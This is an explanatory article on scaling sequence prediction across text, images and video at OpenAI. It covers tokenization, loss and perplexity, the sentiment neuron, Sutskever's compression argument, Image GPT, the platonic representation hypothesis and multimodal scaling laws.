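# Scaling sequence prediction across text, images and video: from CLIP and DALL-E to GPT-4o and Sora

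## What does it mean to treat text, images and video as one prediction problem?

To train a neural network by sequence prediction, engineers split data into a sequence of small units, withhold some of them, and adjust the network until it gives the missing units a high probability. Training on very large amounts of text this way produced the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Engineers can use the same method for images, sound and video once they choose how to divide them into units, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has pursued that idea since at least 2020. Its systems include DALL-E, which generates images from captions; GPT-4o, which handles text, sound and images in one network; and Sora, which generates video.

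A well-known summary of this work comes from May 2024, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left the company the day after GPT-4o came out (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Under the post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called GPT-4o, like Sora a few months earlier, a triumph of Sutskever's vision of "just scaling up sequence prediction for everything". The commenter traced the effort back at least to DALL-E and to CLIP, a system that matches images with captions.

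The remark was an aside, made without argument, in a discussion of why Sutskever had waited so long to resign. Another reader objected that GPT-4o was, as far as they knew, much smaller than GPT-4 and designed to be fast and cheap, which looked more like a break from scaling than a triumph of it. That is a fair objection to the word "scaling", but it doesn't address "sequence prediction for everything". The essay *Is OpenAI OK?*, on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, also traces GPT-4o back to DALL-E, but complains that GPT-4o's architecture had been obvious for years and asks where the company's new ideas were.

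### Tokens

A token is one unit of a sequence that a model reads or predicts. In text, it is usually a piece of a word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary in which each piece has its own number. An image has no natural first unit, so the model's designers have to choose both the units and their order. The simplest choice is to read the pixels row by row, like lines of text. *Autoregressive Models in Vision*, a survey by Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2024), credits the 2016 system PixelRNN with pioneering this approach.

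Pixels make very long sequences. By the survey's estimate, a standard network that generates an N × N image pixel by pixel, without optimizations, needs computation that grows as N⁶, so doubling the width and height multiplies the computation by 64. The usual remedy is an image tokenizer, a network whose encoder reduces the image to a small grid of vectors (lists of numbers) and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Its decoder rebuilds the image from those entries. If the grid is k times smaller than the image on each side, predicting the sequence takes k⁶ times less computation, or about 262,000 times less for k = 8. However, any detail the tokenizer discards is unavailable to the prediction model.

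Engineers similarly cut sound into short slices, and video into blocks that each cover a small area of the picture over a few frames. Text, still images, sound and video are each called a modality, and after this step the network receives them all in the same form.

### Probability, loss and perplexity

The mathematics starts from the chain rule of probability. For any sequence of tokens x₁ to xₙ,

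p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". This is an identity and assumes nothing about the data. It says that a model able to give the right probability for each token from the ones before it has the right probability for the whole sequence, be it a sentence or a photograph. All the error lies in the individual estimates.

Training minimizes a single number, the loss, which is the average surprise per token on real data. A token's surprise is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. A token given probability 1 has zero surprise, while an unlikely one has high surprise. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among.

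In an invented example, the four-word caption "red ball on grass" is followed by a 2 × 2 grid of image codes. In the codebook, 41 and 42 stand for the left and right halves of a round red shape, and 7 stands for green blades.

| Token | Probability, given all earlier tokens | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| ball | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| on | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| grass | 0.10 | 2.303 |
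| code 41 (top left) | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| code 42 (top right) | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| code 7 (bottom left) | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| code 7 (bottom right) | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Whole sequence | 0.0000004 | 14.73 |

The loss is 14.73 ÷ 8, or 1.84 nats per token, and the perplexity is about 6.3. The words alone have a perplexity of about 18 and the codes alone of about 2.2, partly because the caption has already described the picture. If the model would have given code 41 a probability of only 0.02 without the caption, then the caption reduces the loss on that token by 2.5 nats. In this framework, "using the text to predict the image" means only this reduction. The figures also depend on the codebook. A finer one would give more codes, each with a different loss, so comparing losses per token can't show whether a text model is better than an image model.

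To generate an image from a caption, the same model draws a code at random according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the grid is full. The decoder then turns the codes into a picture. If the image codes come first and the words after them, the same procedure writes captions.

### The transformer

All the later systems use a transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It turns each token into a vector and adds information about the token's place in the sequence. In each layer, an operation called attention computes three vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one position's query by another position's key gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first. The network converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and each position receives the weighted average of all the values.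 A small network then processes each position separately. These two steps repeat until the last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

In the example, attention lets the word "grass" raise the probability of code 7 three places later. The arithmetic is the same whether a vector began as a word or as a patch of a picture, which makes the "for everything" in the LessWrong comment technically plausible.

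### Three training goals

Next-token prediction, also called autoregressive modelling, is the chain rule turned into a training procedure. The network reads a real sequence and gives, at each position, a probability for the token that follows. A mask stops attention from reaching later positions, since otherwise the network could simply copy the answer. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

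L(θ) = −Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

which is the total surprise in the worked example, summed over an enormous body of data. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes GPT-4o as an "autoregressive omni model", which places it in this family.

Contrastive learning trains a model to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Take N images with their captions. One network maps each image to a vector, another maps each caption to a vector of the same length, and s(i, j) measures how similar image i is to caption j. The loss for image i is

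−ln [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all N captions and τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. The same calculation runs from captions to images, and training averages the two. In effect this is a multiple-choice test with N options, on which blind choice scores ln N. CLIP learned this way. Such a model gives no probability for the pixels of an image or the words of a caption, and by itself it cannot produce either, so CLIP sits awkwardly in a history of sequence prediction.

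Diffusion trains a model to remove noise. Take a clean image or clip x₀, draw random noise ε of the same size, and mix them:

xₜ = a·x₀ + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

At low noise levels a is close to 1, and at the highest level almost nothing of x₀ remains. The network receives the mixture, the noise level t and usually a caption, and training reduces the squared difference between the noise it predicts and the noise that was added. To generate an image or video, the model starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise it predicts, and repeats this for a number of steps. The whole picture sharpens at once rather than one token at a time. *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI's technical report on Sora, describes text-conditional diffusion models with a transformer that works on "spacetime patches" of compressed video. Sora therefore represents video as a sequence and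 predicts something missing from it, but it does not predict the next token. The comment's phrase fits Sora only in a broad sense, although it fits GPT-4o in the strict sense.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

These goals are used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting a large body of existing data. The data provide the right answer at every step. For example, if the next word after "red ball on" in a caption is "grass", the penalty grows with the probability the model gave to other words.

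In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempt instead of predicting a given continuation. A grader (a person, another model, or a program that checks a proof or runs code) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text and much better at the tasks the grader rewards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains its reasoning models this way to produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer, to try different strategies and to recognise mistakes. When such a model solves a hard problem, its training in prediction does not necessarily explain the success.

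### Three claims

People who speak of scaling up sequence prediction usually have three separate claims in mind.

The scaling claim is that loss falls smoothly and predictably as engineers add parameters, data and computing power. The evidence for it covers more than text. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which the losses on images, video, mathematics and mixed data all followed a power law. Some of the loss comes from randomness in the data, and no model can remove that part.

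The understanding claim is that a model with lower loss has learned more about the world behind the data. The essay *Scaling Hypothesis*, also on Branwen's site, emphasizes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text model, could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after "merely next-word prediction training". But the loss cannot show what a model has learned, so understanding has to be measured with other tests. In the worked example, a model would save 0.69 nats by raising its probability for the word "on" from 0.20 to 0.40, and the same amount by raising its probability for the first patch of grass from 0.40 to 0.80. The first gain might come from learning a common pattern in English, and the second from learning something about where balls lie.

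Another claim is that a single network for all modalities beats several specialised ones. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* gives a practical argument for this. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode chained three models, one to transcribe speech, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud, with average delays of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The middle model received only a transcript, so it could not detect tone of voice, background noise or the presence of several speakers, and it could not laugh or sing in reply. This is a strong reason to expect one network to hold better spoken conversations, but it is not evidence that learning from sound makes a model better at mathematics, or that one network makes better video than a specialist of the same cost.

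One of the claims can be false while another is true. Loss could fall as predicted in every modality while the models learned little physics, and separate networks could come to understand more without anyone ever combining them.

OpenAI's products have not steadily converged on one model for everything. GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, was trained on text, images, audio and video. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, with the audio and video represented partly through transcripts and captions. Yet the model outputs only text, and OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists only text and images as inputs. Neither the training summary nor the system card's section on training states the pretraining goal. The best public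 indication of the goal used for Sora 2, OpenAI's 2025 video model, is Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, in which the model's makers explain why they favour diffusion transformers over autoregressive models.

| System | Release | Modalities | Training goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image GPT | June 2020 | Images, as pixels | Next-token prediction; a variant predicted masked pixels |
| CLIP | January 2021 | Images and text, matched | Contrastive learning |
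| DALL-E | January 2021 | Text in, images out | Next-token prediction over text and image codes |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Text in, images out | Diffusion, using CLIP's representations |
| GPT-4 with vision | September 2023 | Text and images in, text out | Next-token prediction, then reinforcement learning; treatment of images not disclosed |
| Sora | February 2024 (preview) | Text, images and video in; images and video out | Diffusion |
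| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Text, sound, images and video in; text, sound and images out | Next-token prediction; tokenizers not disclosed |
| GPT-4o image generation | March 2025 | Text and images in, images out | Next-token prediction; the step from codes to pixels not disclosed |
| Sora 2 | September 2025 | Text and images in, video with sound out | Diffusion, by its makers' account; details not disclosed |
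| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Text and images in, text out | Pretraining goal not disclosed; then reinforcement learning |

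## Why would better prediction produce understanding?

Training lowers a model's loss, but people want a model that can sort photographs or follow an argument. It is not obvious why better next-token prediction should produce these abilities. OpenAI's first striking evidence that it might came from a model trained on shopping reviews.

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network only to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, of Amazon product reviews. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it in a fixed set of 4,096 numbers. The data comprised 82 million reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text, and one pass through it took about a month on four graphics processors.

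To find out what the summary contained, the researchers ran labelled reviews through the network and trained a simple linear classifier on the final values of the 4,096 units to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier scored 91.8% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, while the previous best system, an ensemble of 30 models, scored 90.2%. A few hundred labelled examples were enough to beat every earlier result.

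When they inspected the classifier's weights, they found that one unit tracked sentiment almost by itself. A threshold on that unit's value classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, and using all 4,096 units raised accuracy only to 92.88%. The best system of the time scored 94.09%. Fixing the unit's value at +1 during generation made the network write favourable reviews, while fixing it at −1 made it write mostly complaints.

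The network learned to represent sentiment without sentiment labels, probably because sentiment helps to predict bytes. Both "great" and "terrible" can follow "this blender is", and a running estimate of the reviewer's sentiment helps to predict which comes next. Radford and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they call it "an open question" why the representation was so clean, and suspect that the LSTM's way of updating each unit separately played a part.

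The network's knowledge was less useful on text unlike its training data. On Yelp reviews of businesses it scored 95.22%, slightly below a linear classifier that used only short word sequences, and multiplying the labelled data by 10,000 raised its accuracy by little more than one percentage point. It also did badly at judging how similar in meaning two descriptions of pictures were. Product reviews seldom mention a restaurant's location or a sea turtle hunting for fish, so learning about either would have done little to lower the training loss. The experiment is good evidence that a predictor learns hidden facts that help it predict its own data, which is a good reason to train on more kinds of data.

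### Prediction as compression

In August 2023, Sutskever gave a general argument for why better prediction should produce understanding, in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley called *An Observation on Generalization*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, the idea dated from 2016, and he chose it partly because he could not discuss OpenAI's current technical work.

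He began with supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer. Here a short proof shows that learning must succeed. If a network can represent |F| different functions and has n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of those functions satisfies

test error − training error ≤ √[ (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n ]

provided the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. With enough data for the size of the network, a low training error guarantees a low test error. Unsupervised learning, in which the data carry no answers, has no such guarantee, because the training goal and the goal people care about are different. Sutskever's proposal was to treat both as compression.

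Prediction and compression are equivalent. Arithmetic coding uses about −log₂ p bits to encode a token that the model gave probability p, and anyone with the same model can decode the result. The red-ball sequence in the previous section, which had a total surprise of 14.73 nats, would take about 21 bits. Lower loss therefore means a smaller file, not counting the space needed to store the model. The review network reached 1.12 bits per byte, enough to compress review text to about a seventh of its original size.

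Now take two datasets: X, a large body of unlabelled data, and Y, the data for the task that matters. A good compressor C should need no more space for the two together than for each separately:

|C(X, Y)| ≤ |C(X)| + |C(Y)|

The difference between the two sides is the structure shared by X and Y that the compressor has managed to use. Suppose X is a library of English books and Y is another English book in a simple letter-substitution cipher. A compressor that handles Y alone has to discover and store its letter patterns from scratch. Given both, it needs little more than the cipher's key to apply everything it has learned about English from X to Y. It can do this without any matching pairs of plain and coded sentences.

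How good could a compressor be? The theoretical limit is Kolmogorov complexity, K(X), the length of the shortest computer program that prints X. No real compressor can beat it by more than a fixed amount, since one way to print X is to write out the compressed file together with the decompression program:

K(X) ≤ |C(X)| + length of C's decompression program + a constant

Similarly, K(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that prints Y when given X as input. Sutskever used this quantity to define successful unsupervised learning. A learner has low regret if the length of its description of Y is close to K(Y | X), meaning that no other method could have got much more help from the unlabelled data X. Low regret does not guarantee that X was useful. If X is random noise, K(Y | X) is about as large as K(Y), so a learner can have low regret even though X gave it no help with Y.

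There is a practical snag. Engineers can train a network on a huge dataset, but they cannot easily hand it the whole dataset as an input to consult. The solution is a standard result, which the blogger yegonkim, in *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, writes as

K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y | X) + O(log K(X, Y))

The last term is tiny beside the others. K(X) is a fixed property of the data, so a shortest description of X and Y together nearly contains a shortest description of Y given X. It is therefore enough to compress all the data together. Next-token training does this in effect, because the surprise summed over a combined dataset is the size of its compressed file, again not counting the model. In a note added in December 2025, yegonkim calls the detour through K(Y | X) unnecessary because the observer has X and Y together from the start, which makes the shortest program for both the natural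 target.

The argument so far consists of theorems, but its final step, from ideal compressors to neural networks, is an analogy. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Sutskever suggested that a deep network is a circuit able to run small programs, that training searches among those programs, and that larger networks come closer to the ideal because they contain more of them. Success in practice makes this plausible, but it can't be true of all data. A short program can print the first billion digits of π, so their Kolmogorov complexity is small, yet a network trained to predict the next digit would almost certainly do no better than chance. As yegonkim points out, the theory ignores how long a program takes to run. Whether text and photographs are more like English in cipher or the digits of π is an empirical question.

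Sutskever himself pointed out that the theory also doesn't explain why a simple linear classifier can so often extract what a network has learned. Kolmogorov complexity concerns the length of a whole program, which need not contain anything like a list of features. A program could predict reviews very well while its estimate of sentiment was spread across thousands of numbers in a form nobody could decode. Compression therefore doesn't explain the most surprising thing about the sentiment neuron, which is how cleanly it represents sentiment.

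### The last page of a detective story

Sutskever had given a simpler version of the argument in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). A network reads a mystery novel up to the point where the detective names the culprit, so the next word is a name. To give the right name a high probability, the network must have followed the plot, or at least done something close to that. He added that understanding is "a bit of a nebulous concept", whereas anyone can measure how well a network predicts the next word.

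If ten suspects in the detective novel are equally likely, working out the culprit lowers the total loss by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is 0.000023 nats per token. A model can lower its loss far more by learning spelling, grammar and the author's favourite phrases, none of which requires following the plot. It may also guess the culprit from the conventions of the genre (the worry that predictors learn such shortcuts is strongest for video). The example is a good argument that a perfect predictor would have to understand the story, but it doesn't establish how low a real model's loss must be before the model understands it too.

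Sutskever also argued, in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that a predictor of human text need not be limited to what humans can do. One could ask a sufficiently capable network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, and it might work out the answer even if no such person exists. The detective story supports this view, since the author chose the culprit before planting the clues, while the reader has to work back from them, so predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. But Sutskever's argument depends on the network extrapolating well beyond its data, and in another interview with Patel in November 2025 he described the generalization of current models as "inadequate".

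### Image GPT

Text is a good place to test the idea because it contains examples of many tasks people care about, such as questions followed by answers and articles followed by summaries. Pixels don't contain such examples. *Image GPT*, OpenAI's post about its 2020 experiment, explains the hope that predicting them would still work by citing analysis by synthesis, the older idea that a model that can draw a recognizable dog must have learned something about what makes a dog.

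*Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, by Chen, Radford and colleagues, applied the transformer design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text model, to images with almost no changes. The researchers shrank each image to 32 × 32, 48 × 48 or 64 × 64 pixels, reduced its colours to a palette of 512, and laid the pixels out row by row. They then trained models with 76 million to 6.8 billion parameters to predict the next pixel, without building in the fact that images are two-dimensional. All the models were trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, without its labels, and the largest was also trained on 100 million web images filtered to resemble ImageNet.

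The team tested what the models had learned with linear probes, which fit a linear classifier to the numbers inside a trained network without changing the network. Radford and colleagues had used the same method with sentiment. On CIFAR-10, a test with ten categories of small images, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 96.3%. SimCLR, a leading contrastive method, scored 95.3%, and a conventional network trained on ImageNet's labels scored 94.0%. ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, was a harder test.

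| Model | Input size | Parameters | Probe accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT-S | 32 × 32 | 76 million | 41.9% |
| iGPT-M | 32 × 32 | 455 million | 54.5% |
| iGPT-L | 32 × 32 | 1.4 billion | 60.3% |
| iGPT-L | 48 × 48 | 1.4 billion | 65.2% |
| iGPT-XL, best layer | 64 × 64 | 6.8 billion | 68.7% |
| iGPT-XL, five layers combined | 64 × 64 | 6.8 billion | 72.0% |
| MoCo (contrastive) | Standard | 375 million | 68.6% |
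| SimCLR (contrastive) | Standard | 375 million | 76.5% |

The relation between loss and probe accuracy is the most direct evidence on whether better prediction produces understanding. Chen and colleagues tested the three smaller models at five points in training, from 65,000 to a million steps. In every model, probe accuracy rose as the loss on unseen images fell. This is what we would expect from the compression argument, and the models could not have copied the answers from their training data, because images do not state them as text can.

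In the plot, however, a larger model had better features than a smaller one at the same loss. So two networks can predict pixels equally well but differ in how much information about objects their features contain, or in how easily a probe can extract it.

The best features were near the middle of the network rather than at the end, where the predictions come out. On CIFAR-10, a probe on the final layer was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than one on the best layer. The training goal also mattered. When a model was trained to fill in a random 15% of the pixels from all the others, its probe accuracy on ImageNet was 6 points lower than that of the next-pixel model. Retraining both whole networks on labelled images closed the gap (66.5% for the masked model, 66.3% for the next-pixel model). Apparently the masked model had learned something just as useful, but in a form that a linear probe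 couldn't use. Sutskever showed this comparison in his 2023 talk and said he could only speculate about the reason.

Next-pixel prediction taught a network to recognize objects, but in 2020 it was a very inefficient way to do so. OpenAI estimated that iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of computing on one V100, a graphics processor of the time, roughly 36 times the 70 or so days for a MoCo model of similar performance. OpenAI called the work a proof of concept and said it required too much computing for practical use in computer vision.

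### The platonic representation hypothesis

If prediction leads models to learn about the world that produced their data, then models trained on different data should become similar, because they are learning about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, whatever type of data they are trained on. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

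To compare a vision model with a language model, they took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they listed the ten other images that the vision model placed nearest to it. They did the same for its caption in the language model, and counted how many items appeared on both lists. The score is the average overlap:

score = average over i of |Nᵥ(i) ∩ Nₗ(i)| ÷ k

where Nᵥ(i) and Nₗ(i) are the two lists for item i and k is their length. A score of 1 means identical neighbours, and unrelated models would score about 0.01.

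The better a language model predicted text, the more its representations resembled those of a vision model trained without captions, as measured by which items each model placed close together. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones also resembled one another more. Huh and colleagues propose three causes. A model that must handle many tasks has fewer workable solutions, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and deep networks favour simple solutions, which is close to Sutskever's point about short programs. They also prove convergence for an idealized world in which every event produces exactly one image and one description, and neither loses any information. The proof covers certain contrastive learners, not next-token prediction, and they acknowledge that real images and text can convey different information. For example, a photograph cannot convey the sentence "I believe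 in the freedom of speech".

The effect was small. The highest score between vision and language was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, and the paper left open whether the rest was noise or real disagreement. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reported a more positive finding, that vision and language models share a representation of meaning whose finer distinctions match human judgments. In 2026, researchers scrutinised the measurements themselves.

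Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with model size even when there is no real similarity. Wider networks have more dimensions in which chance similarities can arise, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The team estimated the scores expected by chance by repeatedly shuffling the pairing of images and captions, then corrected for them. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The similarity in which items are neighbours remained, but the similarity in how far apart they are did not. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares language models with one another, found the same problem on one popular measure of geometry, where untrained networks scored higher than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612).

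The neighbour test can overstate agreement when the pool is small. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the pool to 15 million, and the overlap in the ten nearest neighbours between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A larger pool makes the test harder, but pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. With millions of candidates, the vision model's nearest match tends to be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Agreement stayed stable when the neighbour lists grew with the pool, to 1% of it. Both kinds of model therefore group cars together, but they arrange them differently within the group.

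Koepke and colleagues also checked the trend with 55 language models. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer models' similarity to vision models levelled off instead of following the trend Huh and colleagues had found. The trend partly continued when they used measures close to next-word prediction. This mixed result is evidence against treating similarity to vision models as a general measure of understanding.

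Noisy captions explain some of the levelling off. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, repeated the comparison with 21 language models and found only a moderate trend on Wikipedia's short, noisy captions. With careful human descriptions, the models' similarity to a vision model rose clearly with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (a correlation of 0.66), and on a set of science questions (0.73). The trend persisted when the descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. They found no significant link with scores on school mathematics.

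In the same study, the best pairs of separately trained models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP, whose two halves were trained on matching images and captions. Pairs from the same modality reached about 0.5. However, Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, the coarse setting in which Koepke and colleagues also found agreement. A language model that has never processed an image can evidently learn much of how the visible world divides into kinds of things. There is only weak evidence that it learns the finer arrangement within those kinds, and better language models have not so far closed that gap.

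## How does prediction improve with scale, in one kind of data and in several together?

Image GPT linked lower loss to better features, but only for still images and a handful of models. In October 2020, a larger OpenAI team tested scaling much more broadly in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). They trained transformers to predict the next token in images, video, images paired with captions, and mathematics problems. They used almost the same design throughout, changing little besides width, depth and learning rate, and compared the results with existing measurements on text.

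The image models were trained on about 100 million images from the web, shrunk to 8 × 8, 16 × 16 or 32 × 32 pixels. Each pixel's red, green and blue values were three separate tokens, so a 32 × 32 image became 3,072 tokens. The video data consisted of about 700,000 clips totaling only about 100 hours. An image tokenizer turned each frame into 256 codes, and 16 frames made one sequence. Each caption example had up to 128 tokens of text and a 32 × 32 image. Separate models were trained with text first and with image first, because models trained on both orders had done poorly in early tests. A program generated the mathematics problems, which ranged from arithmetic to calculus, and only the answers counted towards the loss.

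### One formula for four kinds of data

In every case the loss fell along the same kind of curve:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is either the number of parameters, N, or the amount of computing used in training, C. The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large x gets. The second term is the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as x grows. A formula of this kind, fitted to many training runs, is called a scaling law.

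| Data | Irreducible loss (nats per token) | Exponent for model size | Fall in reducible loss with 10 times the parameters | Exponent for computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No estimate | 0.070 | 15% (of the total loss) | 0.048 |
| Images, 8 × 8 | 3.12 | 0.24 | 42% | 0.19 |
| Images, 16 × 16 | 2.64 | 0.22 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Images, 32 × 32 | 2.20 | 0.13 | 26% | 0.10 |
| Images, 32 × 32, given a caption | 2.0 | 0.16 | 31% | 0.15 |
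| Video, as codes | 1.01 | 0.24 | 42% | 0.14 |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.28 | 0.16 | 31% | 0.17 |

The same images have an exponent of 0.24 at 8 × 8 pixels and 0.13 at 32 × 32, so the exponent depends on the format of the data as much as on its content. The exponents therefore do not show that one modality is easier to learn than another.

Henighan and colleagues give the two terms a meaning from information theory. If P is the true distribution of the data and Q is the model's, then

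average surprise = S(P) + D(P‖Q)

where S(P) is the entropy of the data, meaning its real randomness, and D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model matches the data exactly and positive otherwise. They read the irreducible loss as the entropy and the reducible loss as the divergence. On this reading the reducible loss is the amount by which a better model could still compress the data.

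The identity is exact, but matching its terms to the fitted curve requires the team's stated assumption that a transformer with unlimited data, parameters and compute would model the data perfectly. If it would not, the curve levels off above the true entropy. A network trained on the digits of π would presumably level off at ln 10, or 2.3 nats per digit, and the fit would count all of that as irreducible although the digits contain no randomness. The mathematics row shows a similar discrepancy. Each problem has one right answer, so the entropy should be zero, yet the fit gives 0.28 nats. Part of that may arise because the test problems were harder than the training problems. It is therefore safest to read L∞ as the level that this family of models seems to be approaching.

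### The 32 × 32 images

For 32 × 32 images, the fitted loss for a model with N parameters is

L(N) = 2.20 + (N/63)^−0.13 nats per token

| Parameters | Total loss per token | Reducible loss per token | Reducible loss per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.356 | 0.156 | 480 nats |
| 1 billion | 2.316 | 0.116 | 356 nats |

Making the model ten times larger lowers the total loss by only 1.7%, but it lowers the reducible loss by 26%. The loss falls by 124 nats per image, so the larger model gives a typical image a probability about 10⁵⁴ times higher.

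The same formula implies that halving the reducible loss takes about 200 times as many parameters. At 8 × 8 pixels, models with a billion parameters were nearly perfect, coming within a few nats per image of the irreducible loss. Henighan and colleagues estimated that coming within 1 nat would take about 1,900 petaflop-days of computing at 8 × 8, 17 billion at 16 × 16 and 2.7 × 10²⁶ at 32 × 32 (a petaflop-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second). Nobody will model even thumbnails perfectly this way, but they point out that practical tasks don't require it.

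### What the last nats contain

The team argues that training a larger model can be worthwhile even when the loss is already within 7% of the floor, based on an experiment with labelled ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They took the models trained on web images, replaced the output layer with a classifier, and retrained each whole network to name the object in the picture. For comparison, they trained identical networks from random parameters, using only the labelled photographs.

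As the pretrained models grew, their classification error fell according to a power law. It kept falling well past 10 million parameters, where the pixel-prediction loss had already begun to flatten. Networks trained only on the labels overfitted and did not keep improving in this way. Henighan and colleagues concluded that a great deal of semantic information lies in the "last few bits" of pixel-prediction loss near its floor.

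This is good evidence that a model can keep learning useful things as its loss curve flattens. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the last small reductions in loss, because the models differed in size as well as loss, and in the Image GPT experiments larger models had better features even at equal loss. The team offers another explanation, that pretraining keeps a large network from overfitting when it later learns from labels.

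Their work on captions also supports the point. To measure how much a caption helps to predict its image, they subtracted the model's loss on the image with the real caption from its loss with a blank one. This difference estimates the mutual information between caption and image. Before measuring it, they briefly retrained the models on data in which half the captions or images were blank. Without that step, blank captions were unfamiliar to the model, and the estimate was about twice as large.

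An average caption lowered the largest text-to-image models' loss by about 8 nats per image, roughly a thousandth of the total loss of more than 6,000 nats. What the caption conveys is often the part of the picture a person would care about. Most of the rest of the loss concerns textures, edges and exact shades.

To compare models, the team divided the mutual information by the loss on the caption's text. This ratio, which they call infogain, is the share of the caption's information that the model uses, and it cannot exceed 1. The largest text-to-image models reached about 0.1. The ratio grew only with the logarithm of model size, so reaching 0.2 would take about 3 trillion parameters. Many web captions have little to do with their pictures, which limits how high the ratio can go.

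Henighan and colleagues also converted the 8 nats of mutual information into words. Their best captioning models had a loss of about 3.4 nats per word, so a 32 × 32 image carried about as much information as two to three words. The paper isn't quite consistent here, since it also reports that image-to-text models extracted much less information than text-to-image models. Mutual information is in principle the same in both directions, so any gap reflects the models' weakness. The team suggests that extracting meaning from pixels takes more processing than extracting it from words.

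Larger mathematics models did better on problems harder than any in their training data, but only because they had a lower loss on the training problems. Models of different sizes with equal training loss did about equally well on the harder problems. This differs from the Image GPT result, so neither result is a general rule about what size adds beyond lower loss.

### How large should the model be?

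With a fixed amount of computing, engineers can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grew roughly as C^0.7 for every kind of data, where C is the amount of computing, and they advised using most of any additional computing for larger models. This was the paper's most practical result, but later work overturned it.

The researchers had already found that their trends conflicted when extended far enough. The size of a dataset limits how low the loss can go, but their trend for loss against computing power eventually fell below that limit. At least one of the trends had to break before that point. They suggested that the best balance between model size and data might eventually change.

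In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found a much more even balance for text, in the study that introduced the model Chinchilla. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, list Chinchilla's exponents as 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for data. For a thousand times more computing, the 2020 rule recommends a model 126 times larger and only 8 times more data. Chinchilla's rule recommends a model 24 times larger and 42 times more data. The correction left the basic shape of the law intact, but added a separate term for the amount of data, D:

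L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the irreducible loss and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Nearly all later work on several modalities starts from this form.

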